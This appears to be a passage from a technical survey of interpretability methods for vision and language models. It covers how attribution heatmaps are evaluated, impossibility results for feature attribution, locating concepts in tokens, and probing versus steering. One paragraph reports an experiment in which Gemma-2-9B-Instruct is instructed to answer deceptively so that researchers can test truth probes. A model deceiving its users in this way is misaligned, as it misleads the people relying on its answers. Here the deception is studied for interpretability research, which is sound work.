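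Picard and colleagues propose searching for a baseline image that sets all activations just before the class scores to zero, so that it gives the network no evidence for any class. The image looks very different from one network to the next. Although the search may miss the best image, this baseline offered a better trade-off than the standard ones. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

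Insertion and Deletion are still used on newer models. *Less is More* (2025), for instance, uses both to compare heatmaps for CLIP and other models that combine images with text. A method's lead on these metrics is hard to interpret unless it holds under several baselines.

### Training the network on images with gaps

Another approach, ROAR ("remove and retrain", 2019), deletes the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest across the dataset, retrains the network on the damaged images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the retrained network has seen such damage before, unfamiliar gaps alone should no longer lower its accuracy.

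*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) raises two objections to retraining. Each heatmap method is tested on its own retrained network, so the comparison is no longer about one model. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the label. If a method deletes ducks along their outlines, the new network can learn to recognise duck-shaped holes. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and a correct heatmap looks useless. Retraining also lets the network find substitutes. A classifier that relied on bills may learn to use feet once the bills are gone, so its accuracy after retraining is weak evidence of what the original classifier did.

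For their own test, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), they use one network for all heatmap methods. They take a trained network and continue training it with one randomly placed patch blanked out in half of the images. The patch's position doesn't depend on the image or its label, so it can't reveal the label. They then blank out each patch of a test image in turn, record the drop in the class score, and compute the rank correlation between those drops and the heatmap's totals for the same patches. If four patches cause drops of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and their heatmap totals are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the middle two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8. The final score is the average correlation over all test images.

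The extra training barely affected accuracy on whole images, and it made the networks much better at handling a missing patch:

| Network | Accuracy on whole images, before and after | Accuracy with the most damaging patch blanked out, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1%, 76.9% | 41.9%, 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.8%, 75.1% | 42.5%, 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4%, 82.7% | 57.9%, 64.6% |
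| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9%, 75.8% | 34.1%, 38.3% |

The right-hand column also gives a rough idea of how much of the drop in ordinary deletion tests occurs because blank patches are unfamiliar to the network. For ResNet-50, the drop was about 12 points smaller after training with blank patches.

Because the score uses only ranks, it can also be used to compare networks. Doubling all of a network's class scores would double every drop but leave their order unchanged. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 methods and found that networks designed to produce good attribution maps, such as B-cos and BagNet, did better than standard networks. They also found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and the quality of its maps. Signed values often scored better than absolute values, contrary to earlier work. This fits the randomisation results, where taking absolute values hid most of the change in Integrated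 Gradients.

But IDSDS has its own bias. It defines a patch's importance as the drop in score when that patch alone is removed, which is what occlusion measures. An occlusion map with the same patches and replacement would therefore score a perfect 1. In the photograph with two ducks, either duck is enough for a score of 1, so blanking out one changes nothing, and a SHAP map that gives each duck ½ gets no credit for finding them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores combinations of patches, but reply that every explanation simplifies the model and no single level of simplification is correct. That seems fair, but it means that a high score shows agreement with one definition of importance. The test also can't assess detail within a patch, and it examines a slightly altered network rather than the original.

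### The impossibility theorem

All of these tests compare maps with one another. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead asked what anyone can infer from a map, even one computed perfectly. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are both *complete* (the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline) and *linear*. With a linear method, if the model's score is a sum of terms that each use one feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own term.

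The user wants to know how the score responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. For example, would a slightly darker bill raise the score or lower it? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour the user is asking about with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this one.

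Now consider any rule that uses the feature's attribution to decide between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model, taking the worst case of each. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both rates, and always answering "falling" gives 1 for one rate and 0 for the other. The rates add up to 1 in each case, and no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total.

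A model with one feature shows why. Let x be the darkness of the bill, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Network A computes f(x) = x. Network B rises from 0 to 2 at x = ½, then falls along the line 3 − 2x to 1 at x = 1. Both networks score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. Yet darkening the bill a little more raises the score in A and lowers it in B. The general proof extends this construction to many features. It fixes the function's behaviour near the image and changes the function elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Two networks can therefore also behave identically near an image and receive different attributions.

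The theorem shows that users can't safely draw certain conclusions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which isn't quite right.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative for networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and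 LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

Most people look for regions in a heatmap, but the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels at a time. Their experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a bright patch covering a whole lake than about a single pixel. The theorem itself extends to groups of features, so it also applies to regions.

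*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, a ranking of them cannot be both faithful to each network and stable across training runs unless it leaves some features unordered. Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate waterbird classifiers, one relying more on bills and the other on necks. A faithful ranking must put bills first for one network and necks first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The core proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version. The result matters to someone who wants conclusions about bills and necks that hold across training runs, but it is less of an obstacle for someone investigating one trained network.

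### Which questions survive?

An attribution still measures what it is defined to measure, which for SHAP and Integrated Gradients is each input feature's share of the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. The theorem rules out inferring from those numbers what would happen if someone changed the image.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for network A and −2 for network B. They also note that all the methods they tested recover the behaviour of a linear model. Neither result helps much with a deep network and a change as large as removing a lake. Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion lie outside the theorem because their values don't generally add up to the required total, but that doesn't guarantee that they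 work for such changes in a deep network.

A researcher can test whether the output depends on a feature by changing that feature and running the network. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, enough runs will reveal whether it does, with any desired reliability. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark. Checking whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way. Testing a specific change takes far fewer runs. Replacing the lake with grass and comparing the two "waterbird" scores takes two, though the result still depends on how similarly the network processes the inserted grass and real grass. A heatmap can help the researcher choose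 which change to test, even when it can't show the effect of that change.

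## How is a concept located in particular words or image patches?

To locate a concept such as "water" in a photograph or a text, an analyst scores every token against a vector for that concept. The result depends first on how the analyst builds the vector.

### Building a concept vector

The simplest approach is to average examples. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, give the standard formula, the difference in means:

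v = (mean of r over P) − (mean of r over N)

Here P is a set of examples with the concept, N is a set of examples without it, and r is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The second term is left out when examples without the concept are hard to define.

Subtracting the mean of the other patches can change which patches score highest. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, "water" and "outdoors". Water patches average (3, 4), because most water is outdoors, and other patches average (0, 3). The mean of the water patches alone gives the vector (3, 4), while the difference gives (3, 1). A patch of grass at (0, 5) scores 20 with the first vector and 5 with the second. A kitchen sink full of water at (3, 0) scores 9 with both, so only the difference ranks the sink above the grass. Goldberg and colleagues also average positive examples only, but they first subtract the average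 activation of the whole training set, which has a similar effect.

A linear separator is a classifier trained to give positive scores to examples with the concept and negative scores to the rest. Its weights serve as the concept vector. A difference in means includes every property that differs on average between the two sets, such as blueness. Training a separator adjusts its weights to reduce errors, so it can give blueness less weight if blue skies keep causing false positives.

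Other methods look for directions without using labels. Goldberg and colleagues sorted token activations into 1,000 clusters and used the centre of each as a candidate vector. They also used separators trained to recognise the clusters, and feature directions from sparse autoencoders. To compare these candidates with labelled concepts, they matched each concept to the candidate that detected it best in labelled validation data, so the "unsupervised" vectors in their results still depended on labels at this last step.

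If the concept is one of the network's own output classes, finding its vector requires no examples. For vision transformers, Su and colleagues use the row of the matrix that scores the class. They then compare concept vectors with the outputs of attention heads, which locates a concept in the network's components rather than in the tokens of an input.

### From token scores to a map

Given a concept vector v for "water", the procedure for one photograph is short:

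1. Run the network and record the activation z of every patch at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the concept score ⟨z, v⟩ of every patch.
3. For location, display the scores as a map, or mark the patches whose scores exceed a threshold.
4. For detection, combine the patch scores into a single number and compare it with a threshold.

Researchers usually choose the layer and the threshold using labelled validation data. Goldberg and colleagues tried six to nine depths in each model and chose the best one for each concept. For image concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that accepts text and images, the best layer was most often 78% to 90% of the way through the network.

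How patch scores are combined, or pooled, can determine whether a concept is detected. Suppose ten patches of a photograph show a pond and score 6 for water, while the other 186 score 0. The mean is about 0.3. A second photograph has no water, but every patch slightly resembles water and scores 0.4, so mean pooling ranks this photograph higher. Max pooling, which keeps only the highest score, gives the first photograph 6 and the second 0.4, so it ranks them correctly. However, a single patch with a mistakenly high score can then cause a false positive.

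Researchers have also used the score of the class token and the score of the last token, which in many language models can draw on all the text before it.

### Most tokens inside a concept don't stand out

Goldberg and colleagues measured how well token scores separate labelled regions from everything else. One of their datasets, OpenSurfaces, contains photographs in which people outlined materials such as wood, fabric and tile. For each material and layer, the researchers set a threshold above the scores of 98% of tokens in photographs without the material. They then counted how many tokens inside the labelled regions exceeded that threshold.

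That share grew with depth and levelled off at about 40% in the middle layers. So even at the best layer, most tokens that showed wood scored in the same range as nearly all tokens from photographs with no wood. The share was generally lower for text datasets.

At those rates, a map of a photograph with 50 water patches would mark about 20 of them and miss the other 30. The method's map of a photograph without water would mark about 4 of the 196 patches. An analyst can't tell a weak true signal from a false one from a single map.

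The 40% also doesn't reflect how well the scores separate a lake from a duck swimming on it, which is a difficult part of locating a concept. The outside tokens came only from photographs without the concept. That makes sense for studying the concept vector, because attention can carry information about water to other patches in the same photograph.

Still, most photographs that contained a material had at least one token above the 98% threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators, and argue that they provide the reliable evidence of a concept.

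### Detecting a concept from its strongest tokens

If that is right, max pooling should detect concepts better than the alternatives. The next table gives F1 scores for linear separators in the Llama model. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found) and has a maximum of 1. "Prompting" means asking the model directly whether the concept is present.

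| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Class token | Prompting | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
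| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

These models have no class token for text, so that column uses the average of the token activations, with concept vectors trained on such averages. The strongest token gave the best result in 47 of 48 comparisons, which covered these six datasets, two models for each, and four kinds of concept vector. The comparison with prompting is the least fair, because the concept vectors had labelled training data and a tuned threshold for every concept, while the prompt used one fixed question and no examples.

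The score also depends on the kind of vector. On COCO, the linear separator scored 0.83 in Llama, compared with 0.75 for the mean of examples and 0.73 for each of the two cluster-based vectors.

Max pooling, which was already in use before this work, could work just as well if nearly every water patch had a distinctive score, so its success doesn't prove that only the strongest tokens are informative. Goldberg and colleagues therefore kept max pooling and varied the threshold to change the share of labelled tokens above it. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of these tokens were above the threshold, and it got worse as the threshold fell.

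Max pooling itself causes some of that decline. If the threshold let through 2% of the tokens outside the concept, and false alarms in different patches were independent, a photograph of 196 patches would have at least one false alarm about 98% of the time. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the actual rate would be lower, but a rule that responds to any single token still needs a very strict threshold. A rule that required several tokens with moderately high scores might find useful evidence at looser thresholds, but the experiment doesn't test one.

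The best share also varied, but when the researchers repeated the search at every layer, it was 30% or less for most concepts and generally 10% to 30% in the later layers of image models. A fixed threshold at the top 10% still beat the best alternative method on seven of eight datasets, including two partly artificial ones. The exception was PERSUADE, where the score fell from 0.64 to 0.52, below the 0.55 for averaged activations.

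Goldberg and colleagues don't know why the best share differs between concepts. A concept's size in the image may be part of the reason. A top-10% threshold keeps about five patches of a lake that covers 50, but on average only 0.3 patches of a beak that covers three.

Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. On COCO, mean pooling and the strongest token both gave an F1 of 0.58, and detection stayed about the same whether the threshold let through a small or large share of the labelled tokens. The researchers suggest that training an autoencoder to use few features suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which leaves less contrast between the top scores and the moderate ones. They also had to use existing autoencoders, each trained on a single layer, so these features did not benefit from the choice of layer that helped the other vectors.

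### How attention could produce a few very high scores

Goldberg and colleagues trace the high scores to attention heads that deal with the concept twice. Such a head attends more strongly between tokens that both have high scores for the concept, and what it carries across adds to the concept score of the receiving token. If the head does nothing else, the score sᵢ of token i changes to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax of γ sᵢ sⱼ over all tokens j

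γ sets how much the concept affects attention, and λ sets how much the head adds. Suppose there are ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and that γ = λ = 0.5.

| Score before | Average score of the tokens it attends to | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (eight tokens) | 0.30 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 2 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.48 |

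A token with a score of 0 attends to all ten tokens equally, so it receives their average score, 0.3. The token with a score of 2 attends much more to itself and to the token with a score of 1. The gap between the tokens at 0 and 1 grows from 1 to 1.14, and the gap between the tokens at 1 and 2 grows from 1 to 1.20, so the top token separates from the rest fastest.

In general, a layer of this kind multiplies each gap by 1 + λγV, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the gap. The factor is larger for upper gaps when the attention-weighted scores are positively skewed, meaning that a few are far above the rest. If eight tokens start at 2, one at 1 and one at 0, the result reverses, and the lower gap grows to 1.08 while the upper one grows to only 1.04. The head exaggerates an existing asymmetry, but the theory doesn't explain how that asymmetry first arises.

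After enough layers, the ratio between the high scores approaches 1. Suppose two tokens have reached 20 and 30, and the rest are near 0. With scores this large, softmax gives almost all the attention of both tokens to the one at 30, so each gains 0.5 × 30 = 15. Their scores rise to 35 and 45, and then to 57.5 and 67.5. The gap stays at 10, but the lower score rises from 67% of the higher one to 78% and then 85%. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks end well before this effect dominates, partly because other heads and the MLP layers add noise that delays it.

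Their evidence that such heads exist is fairly good. They compared each head's alignment with a concept against 5,000 random directions, and every concept had at least one aligned head in every model, with a median of six. For 80 of 83 pairs of concept and model, removing aligned heads shrank the gap between the top 5% of tokens and typical ones more than removing random heads did. The exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP.

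This test covered two datasets, at one depth per model, and measured scores directly after the attention layer. It shows that aligned heads widen the gap at that point, but not how much of the final pattern they account for. The theory also describes tokens within one input, while the 5% to 10% result pools tokens from many inputs. Some images may have higher scores throughout, and attention within an image wouldn't explain that.

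### Locating concepts in text

The same procedure works on words, though labels in text are harder to interpret. One review of El Capitan, a version of Apple's operating system, begins "Download speed is incredibly slow". The dataset assigns topics to whole sentences, so the word "is" gets the topic label "download", just as the word "download" does. A good concept vector should give "is" a low score. Labelling whole passages when only a few words are evidence for the topic may partly explain why so few labelled tokens stand out in text.

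Other text concepts may not correspond to individual words. One of the two concepts in PERSUADE is "counterclaim", a passage that presents the opposing side of an argument. Whether a sentence is a counterclaim depends on what the rest of the essay argues.

Few text collections mark where a concept occurs, so Goldberg and colleagues made some. They had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around emotional Reddit comments, so the position of the emotion was known. They did something similar with sarcastic tweets from the iSarcasm dataset. On those sarcasm texts, the strongest token was the best detector in only one of eight comparisons. The researchers suspect this result is a side effect of the artificial text but couldn't identify the cause.

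In the sarcasm dataset, each sarcastic text contains a person's original tweet surrounded by sentences from GPT-4o. The texts without sarcasm are sincere versions of the same ideas, which GPT-4o expanded into short posts. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising human writing, without detecting sarcasm, and writing style is spread over many words. High scores on this dataset are weak evidence that a method has located sarcasm.

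### Heatmaps that explain a concept score

Raw concept scores show which tokens hold information about water, but not which tokens supplied it. An analyst can look for the source by using an attribution method to explain the concept instead of the label. Goldberg and colleagues used nine such methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, to explain the average cosine similarity between the token activations and a target vector. The resulting maps show which parts of the input made the activations resemble the target.

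The comparison used two targets. The first was the ordinary concept vector, which is the same for every input. The second was a local vector, the average activation of the input's own SuperActivators. In a kitchen photograph from COCO, the LIME map for "person" also covered jars and pans when it used the ordinary vector, but concentrated on the person when it used the local one. On COCO and PERSUADE, the local target matched or improved the overlap with human labels for all nine methods.

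Raw scores, which need no attribution method, showed the opposite pattern on iSarcasm. The table gives F1 scores for maps from linear separators in the Llama model, measured against the labelled passages.

| Method | Ordinary concept vector | Target from the text's own strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw concept scores | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.88 |
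| RISE | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Raw scores with the ordinary vector beat every method in the table except RISE, although they need only one run of the network. In the Qwen text model, they reached 0.85, the same as RISE with the local target. The doubts about iSarcasm apply here too, because a map could find the labelled passage by detecting which part a person wrote. But that would help every method, so the reversal between raw scores and attribution methods still needs an explanation.

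One possible reason is that the local target contains everything its tokens have in common, not only the concept. Suppose activations have two dimensions, "water" and "blue", and the strongest water patches in a photograph average (4, 4), which becomes the target. A patch of blue sky at (0, 4) has a dot product of 16 with this target, higher than the 8 for a patch of pale water at (2, 0). With the vector (1, 0), which stands for water alone, the sky scores 0 and the pale water scores 2.

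The researchers also measured the maps' faithfulness with insertion and deletion scores. The local target did better on both; for SHAP on COCO, the insertion score rose from 0.403 to 0.439 and the deletion score fell from 0.006 to 0.005. However, these metrics measure similarity to the target, and each map seems to have been judged against its own target. An image's tokens will tend to resemble an average of some of them more than a vector built from other images, which would raise the insertion score even if the map were no better. Overlap with human labels is a fairer comparison of the two targets, though it measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. None of these tests involves the network's own label for the image.

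### Concept maps from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can produce maps for thousands of concepts at once, without labelled examples. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained one on CLIP's vectors for individual image patches. Many earlier autoencoders for such models used one vector for the whole image, so their features couldn't be located within it. The *CFM* autoencoder computes each feature's strength in every patch, and these strengths directly form a heatmap for that feature.

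CLIP's patch activations are noisy, so one method first smooths them by averaging the activations of similar patches. It measures similarity with DINO, a vision network trained without labels. A small extra layer learns to reproduce DINO's similarity measurements, so the finished system needs only one forward pass.

Smoothing makes the maps more coherent but changes what they mean. If nine patches of a lake contain a clear water signal and a tenth does not, averaging gives the tenth some of their signal. The map may then cover the whole lake partly because DINO groups those patches together, even if CLIP's activation at the tenth did not represent water. This helps with outlining lakes but makes it harder to tell what CLIP computed at a particular patch.

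The autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Training requires the first group of features to reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages early features to represent broad concepts and later ones to add detail. The method names each feature with the text label whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction.

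Wittenmayer and colleagues also find relationships between features by checking which ones are active at the same patches. Suppose "sailboat" is active at three patches with strengths of 3, 2 and 5, and "boat" is also active at the first and third. The share of the sailboat signal that coincides with "boat" is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, "boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat". The reverse share would be low, since most boat patches show other boats. Applying the same calculation to whole images would link "cow" with "field", because the two often appear in the same photograph. The patch-level calculation avoids this mistake because they rarely occupy the same patch. The researchers use these relationships to improve the names. In a user study of about 1,000 features, with five people for each, they found the concepts highly consistent.

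An analyst who already has a list of concepts may prefer to train the autoencoder to find them. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept two outputs: a score between 0 and 1 for whether it is present, and a mask for where it is. Detection and location therefore don't depend on the same threshold. The training labels come from two other models. A vision-language model labels whether the image shows a beard, for example, and a segmentation model outlines it. If the first model detects no beard, the outline is made blank. A second set of features, trained without labels, captures what the listed concepts leave out.

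To test whether the system locates concepts correctly, Ding and colleagues trained it on facial concepts. They then reconstructed the activations of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, from the concept outputs alone. If those outputs are confined to the face, the reconstruction should be worse in the background. In three early layers, the background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error on the face. For an earlier method that learned only from presence labels, the ratio was 0.98 to 1.02.

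This supports using masks in training, but the test only separates faces from backgrounds, so it would not catch a "beard" mask that covered the forehead. The researchers also left out the deeper layers, where the network has mixed information from different positions. Because the masks come from a separate segmentation model, an accurate mask shows that the layer contains enough information to outline a beard, but the classifier may not use that information.

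## Does finding a concept at a token show that the model uses it there?

The bright patches in a concept map of "water" may not show water, even if their activations match the concept vector, because a patch's activation can describe another part of the image. Such a match also doesn't establish that the network used the concept to produce its label, because a network can represent something that has no effect on its output.

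### Patches that describe the whole image

Because attention mixes patches, a background patch can carry information about the object. In large vision transformers, some background patches also lose much of their own content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2.4% of patches in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers appear mostly in plain areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. The researchers trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contain.

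| What the linear model predicts from one patch | Ordinary patches | Outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The image's ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The bird species in the image (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| The aircraft model in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

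Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. The token for a patch of empty sky may therefore hold more information about the species of a duck elsewhere in the image than about the sky.

The length of these vectors also distorts concept maps, because a concept score is a dot product. If the concept vector has length 1, a water patch whose vector has length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 scores 30, while a sky patch whose vector has length 500 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 50. The sky would then be the brightest part of the "water" map. Dividing each score by the length of the patch's vector corrects the ranking, but it can't restore the local content that the network discarded.

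To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues add a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values and take part in attention like the patches. The network discards them at the end. Models trained with registers had no outliers, and a method that finds objects from DINOv2's patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard test. With OpenCLIP's features, the same method got slightly worse, from 38.8 to 37.1. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers to a trained model without retraining it.

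Registers make patch maps cleaner, but they may weaken the connection between patches and the output. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can take global information from the registers, which makes it harder to trace that information to a place in the image. Registers also may not simply take over the role of outlier patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers with high-level visual concepts and outlier patches with texture and structure, and describes the two as complementary.

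### Concepts that are active away from their object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 model with four registers and recorded where each feature was active across 1.4 million images. Exactly one feature was active only on the class token, and it was active in every image, so it seems to identify the token rather than anything in the picture. Hundreds were active only on registers, and the ones they inspected tracked properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Scoring only the patches would miss all of these features.

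The features that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts are more misleading. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active across much of the image but not on the animal. It looked like a background detector, yet its activation disappeared when the researchers masked the animal. In the photograph of the duck, such a feature would be active on the lake, and an analyst might conclude that the network relied on water. Masking the duck would show that the feature depended on it.

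Fel and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a map of the tokens where a concept is active with a map of the image regions whose removal makes the concept disappear. Their evidence for Elsewhere concepts comes from selected classes, and they measured importance for a linear classifier added to DINOv2, which has no labels of its own. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a concept can appear on a map away from its source.

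### Named concepts on vision transformers

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) applies one concept method to convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For each class, a language model lists 25 visual concepts. CLIP then scores how well each concept matches each image region, which is marked with a red circle. The method holds these scores fixed and learns one vector per concept, so that the score-weighted vectors add up to the classifier's activations. For a new image, it keeps the vectors fixed and solves for the scores, which become the concept maps.

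On ResNet-34, the maps usually covered the right parts, such as the neck of a guitar. Deleting the most important concepts also damaged the prediction, giving a deletion score of 0.902 (higher is better on this version of the test). On ViT-B/16, the deletion score was 0.02 and most maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile. A few maps for concepts defined by colour or texture, such as the "yellow peel" of a banana, still covered the right place.

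The 0.02 is weak evidence about whether the transformer used these concepts. Akash and colleagues edited the patches just before the last block but left the class token intact, and that token already contained information from the patches. They acknowledge that the score therefore can't be compared with those for convolutional networks. The intact class token probably also explains much of the transformer's 0.98 on the insertion test, since it could support the right label whatever the patches contained. The diffuse maps are better evidence of a problem with location, although "cold blooded" has no obvious place in a photograph.

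One response is to examine what a patch sends to the class token instead of what the patch contains. *TraceCLIP* (2026) takes the vector that each head carries from patch i to the class token, A₀ᵢ W_O W_V xᵢ, sums these vectors over the heads, and compares the result with CLIP's text vectors. This comes closer to measuring use, because a patch that gets almost no attention from the class token contributes almost nothing. However, xᵢ already contains information from other patches, so the contribution from a sky patch may still represent the duck.

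### Information that the network ignores

A linear probe is a linear separator trained to test whether activations contain certain information. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is decodable. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, "duck" and "water", and the network computes its "waterbird" score from the first alone. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the water information perfectly, but changing the water dimension cannot affect the score. This can easily happen in a transformer, because information can stay in the residual stream even if no later layer reads it.

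A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, gives the example of training data in which the target object is always a red mug. A probe meant to find the target may then only locate the red mug. Better test data can expose this mistake, but even a probe that detects the right variable doesn't show that the model uses it.

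To test whether the model uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. The table shows three ways to do this for an activation h and a "water" direction v of length 1. The photograph has a duck value of 3 and a water value of 4, and the network's score is duck + 2 × water = 11.

| Test | New activation | Water value | Score if the network uses water | Score if it uses only the duck |
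|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | h | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Remove the direction | h − (v·h)v | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Steer along it by 2 | h + 2v | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Swap in the water value from another photograph, h′ | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Removal can fail to show that the network uses a concept if the network also stores that concept elsewhere, and a value of 0 may be as unnatural as a black patch in an image. Steering shows that the network can respond to a direction, but a strong push may have effects that the concept never has at its normal strength. Swapping uses a value that the network produced for a real input, but swapping the whole activation instead of one direction also replaces everything else in it.

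Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to test a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

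The shared features lead partly because the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The effect on the probe's own reading is more informative. The probe-only features shifted it by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features, so the reading can change a lot while most answers stay the same. The effect on answers may be weak partly because a feature can match the probe's direction without being active on these statements. Features chosen with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers.

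### Good detectors can be poor steering directions

A failed steering test is hard to interpret, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose the first number in an activation is water + brightness and the second is brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact amount of water, so the best probe is (1, −1). If photographs with and without water are equally bright on average, the difference between their mean activations points along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises water by 1 and leaves brightness unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises water by 2 but also lowers brightness by 1, because of the same −1 that cancels out brightness in the probe.

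Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models. Let Δμ be the difference in means and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. They compared directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

A small λ corrects strongly for other variation, as the best probe does in the example, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. For a fair comparison, the researchers scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, a direction in between was 27% to 56% more effective than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the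 researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered without error whether a statement was true, but small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect on behaviour. The model may not have used the information, or the direction may have been good for detecting truth but poor for changing behaviour. Distinguishing between these explanations requires at least a second test using the difference in means as the direction.

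### Steering four known concepts

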